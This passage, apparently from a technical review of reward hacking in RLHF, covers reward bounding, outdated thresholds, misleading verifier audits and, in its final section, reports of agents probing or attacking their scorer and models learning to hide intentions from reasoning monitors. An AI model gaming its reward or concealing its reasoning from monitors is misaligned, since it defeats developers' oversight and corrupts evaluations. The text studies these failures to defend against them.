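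Bounding the reward for each answer prevents this failure. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time can't add more than 0.01 to the average. The bound also limits how common an exploit can become. Under the best KL-regularised policy with KL coefficient β, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β). For β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.2%. A Lagrange multiplier weakens this limit as it grows, because it widens the range of the reward.

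The bound has to apply to each answer. Applying it to the average makes the problem worse, because once the average is high, there is little reward left to gain, so the best policy moves back towards the reference while keeping its few extreme answers.

Bounding has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward leaves it indifferent to the size of a huge loss. Similarly, a clipped harm score can be the same for a catastrophic answer as for a moderately harmful one, and CVaR can't restore the difference once clipping has removed it.

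Bounded or light-tailed rewards can also fail if their errors depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward that is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre answers. Selecting for the highest scores then favours mediocre answers whose scores were raised by error. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

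### When thresholds and judges go out of date

A threshold is valid only for the conditions under which the developer set it. In the HC-RLHF example, the policy had a cost of −5 on most prompts and 20 on 5% of them. If the difficult prompts become 20% of what users send, the average cost rises to 0 even if the policy doesn't change. Retraining a reward model can also shift all its scores by a constant, so a floor of 2 may no longer correspond to the same quality. Developers can detect this shift by rescoring a fixed set of old answers, but they need new human ratings to find out whether the proxy point has also moved.

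Judges need updating too, but the obvious test for when to update them can fail. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks with two requirements, such as a correct answer in the right format. A developer tests the format checker on the policy's latest answers by measuring how well its scores separate successes, which meet both requirements, from failures. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half.

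Let q be the share of failures that have the right format but a wrong answer. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\mathrm{own}} + q\,A_{\mathrm{cross}},$$

where A_own compares successes with format failures and A_cross compares them with well-formatted wrong answers. A perfect format checker has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, because it gives every well-formatted answer the same score. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2. As the policy masters the format, q approaches 1 and the AUC of a perfect checker falls towards 0.5, the same as guessing.

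This happened on school maths problems. Training raised the share of complete successes from 30% to 65%, while the AUC of a learned format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though the checker still separated successes from format failures almost perfectly. In a test on engine designs, a perfect checker had a lower AUC than an imperfect one, because the imperfect checker's scores also partly reflected the other requirement.

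Retraining a good checker because of the low AUC can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński used language models to propose ways of processing heart recordings within limits on time and memory. The original checkers had an AUC of 1.000 when tested on whether proposals met those limits. Retraining them on the improved policy's answers, with overall success as the label, lowered the AUC to 0.88–0.91 for neural networks and 0.52–0.57 for decision trees. Using the retrained checkers to choose among 16 proposals also increased violations of the limits by 1 to 6 percentage points.

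Correct labels didn't always prevent the damage. In one setting, the AUC of a checker retrained with labels for the limits themselves fell to 0.765, because the improved policy rarely broke the limits and so provided few failures to learn from. Adding answers from the original policy kept the AUC at 1.000 in every setting.

These checkers were small, and no policy was trained against the updated versions, so the size of the effect for large language-model judges is unknown. The arithmetic applies to any judge tested this way. Developers should test each judge on the failures it exists to catch and keep old failures in its training data. They also need fresh answers, because old failures don't show new exploits. Even then, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

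### Behaviour aimed at the scoring

The failures described so far can occur even if the policy has no representation of the scorer. Wang and colleagues describe a further stage in which a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and as something it can influence. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the scorer worked.

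Adding a constraint against reward hacking gives the policy another score to satisfy. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. IR3's ceiling on an inferred hacking reward carries a similar risk, because the policy can meet the ceiling either by giving up the hack or by switching to a version that the flagged features don't capture.

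The best available safeguard is to keep some checks out of training, so that the policy isn't rewarded for exploiting their errors. Holding back prompts isn't enough. HC-RLHF tests its policies on new prompts but scores them with the cost model used in training, so a policy that has learned to exploit that model's errors can pass. A separate check avoids this, but training then can't use its signal to correct the behaviour.

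A separate check also loses value if developers retrain until a policy passes. Suppose the check misses one hacking policy in ten. If a developer trains five policies that all hack, and the misses are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass.
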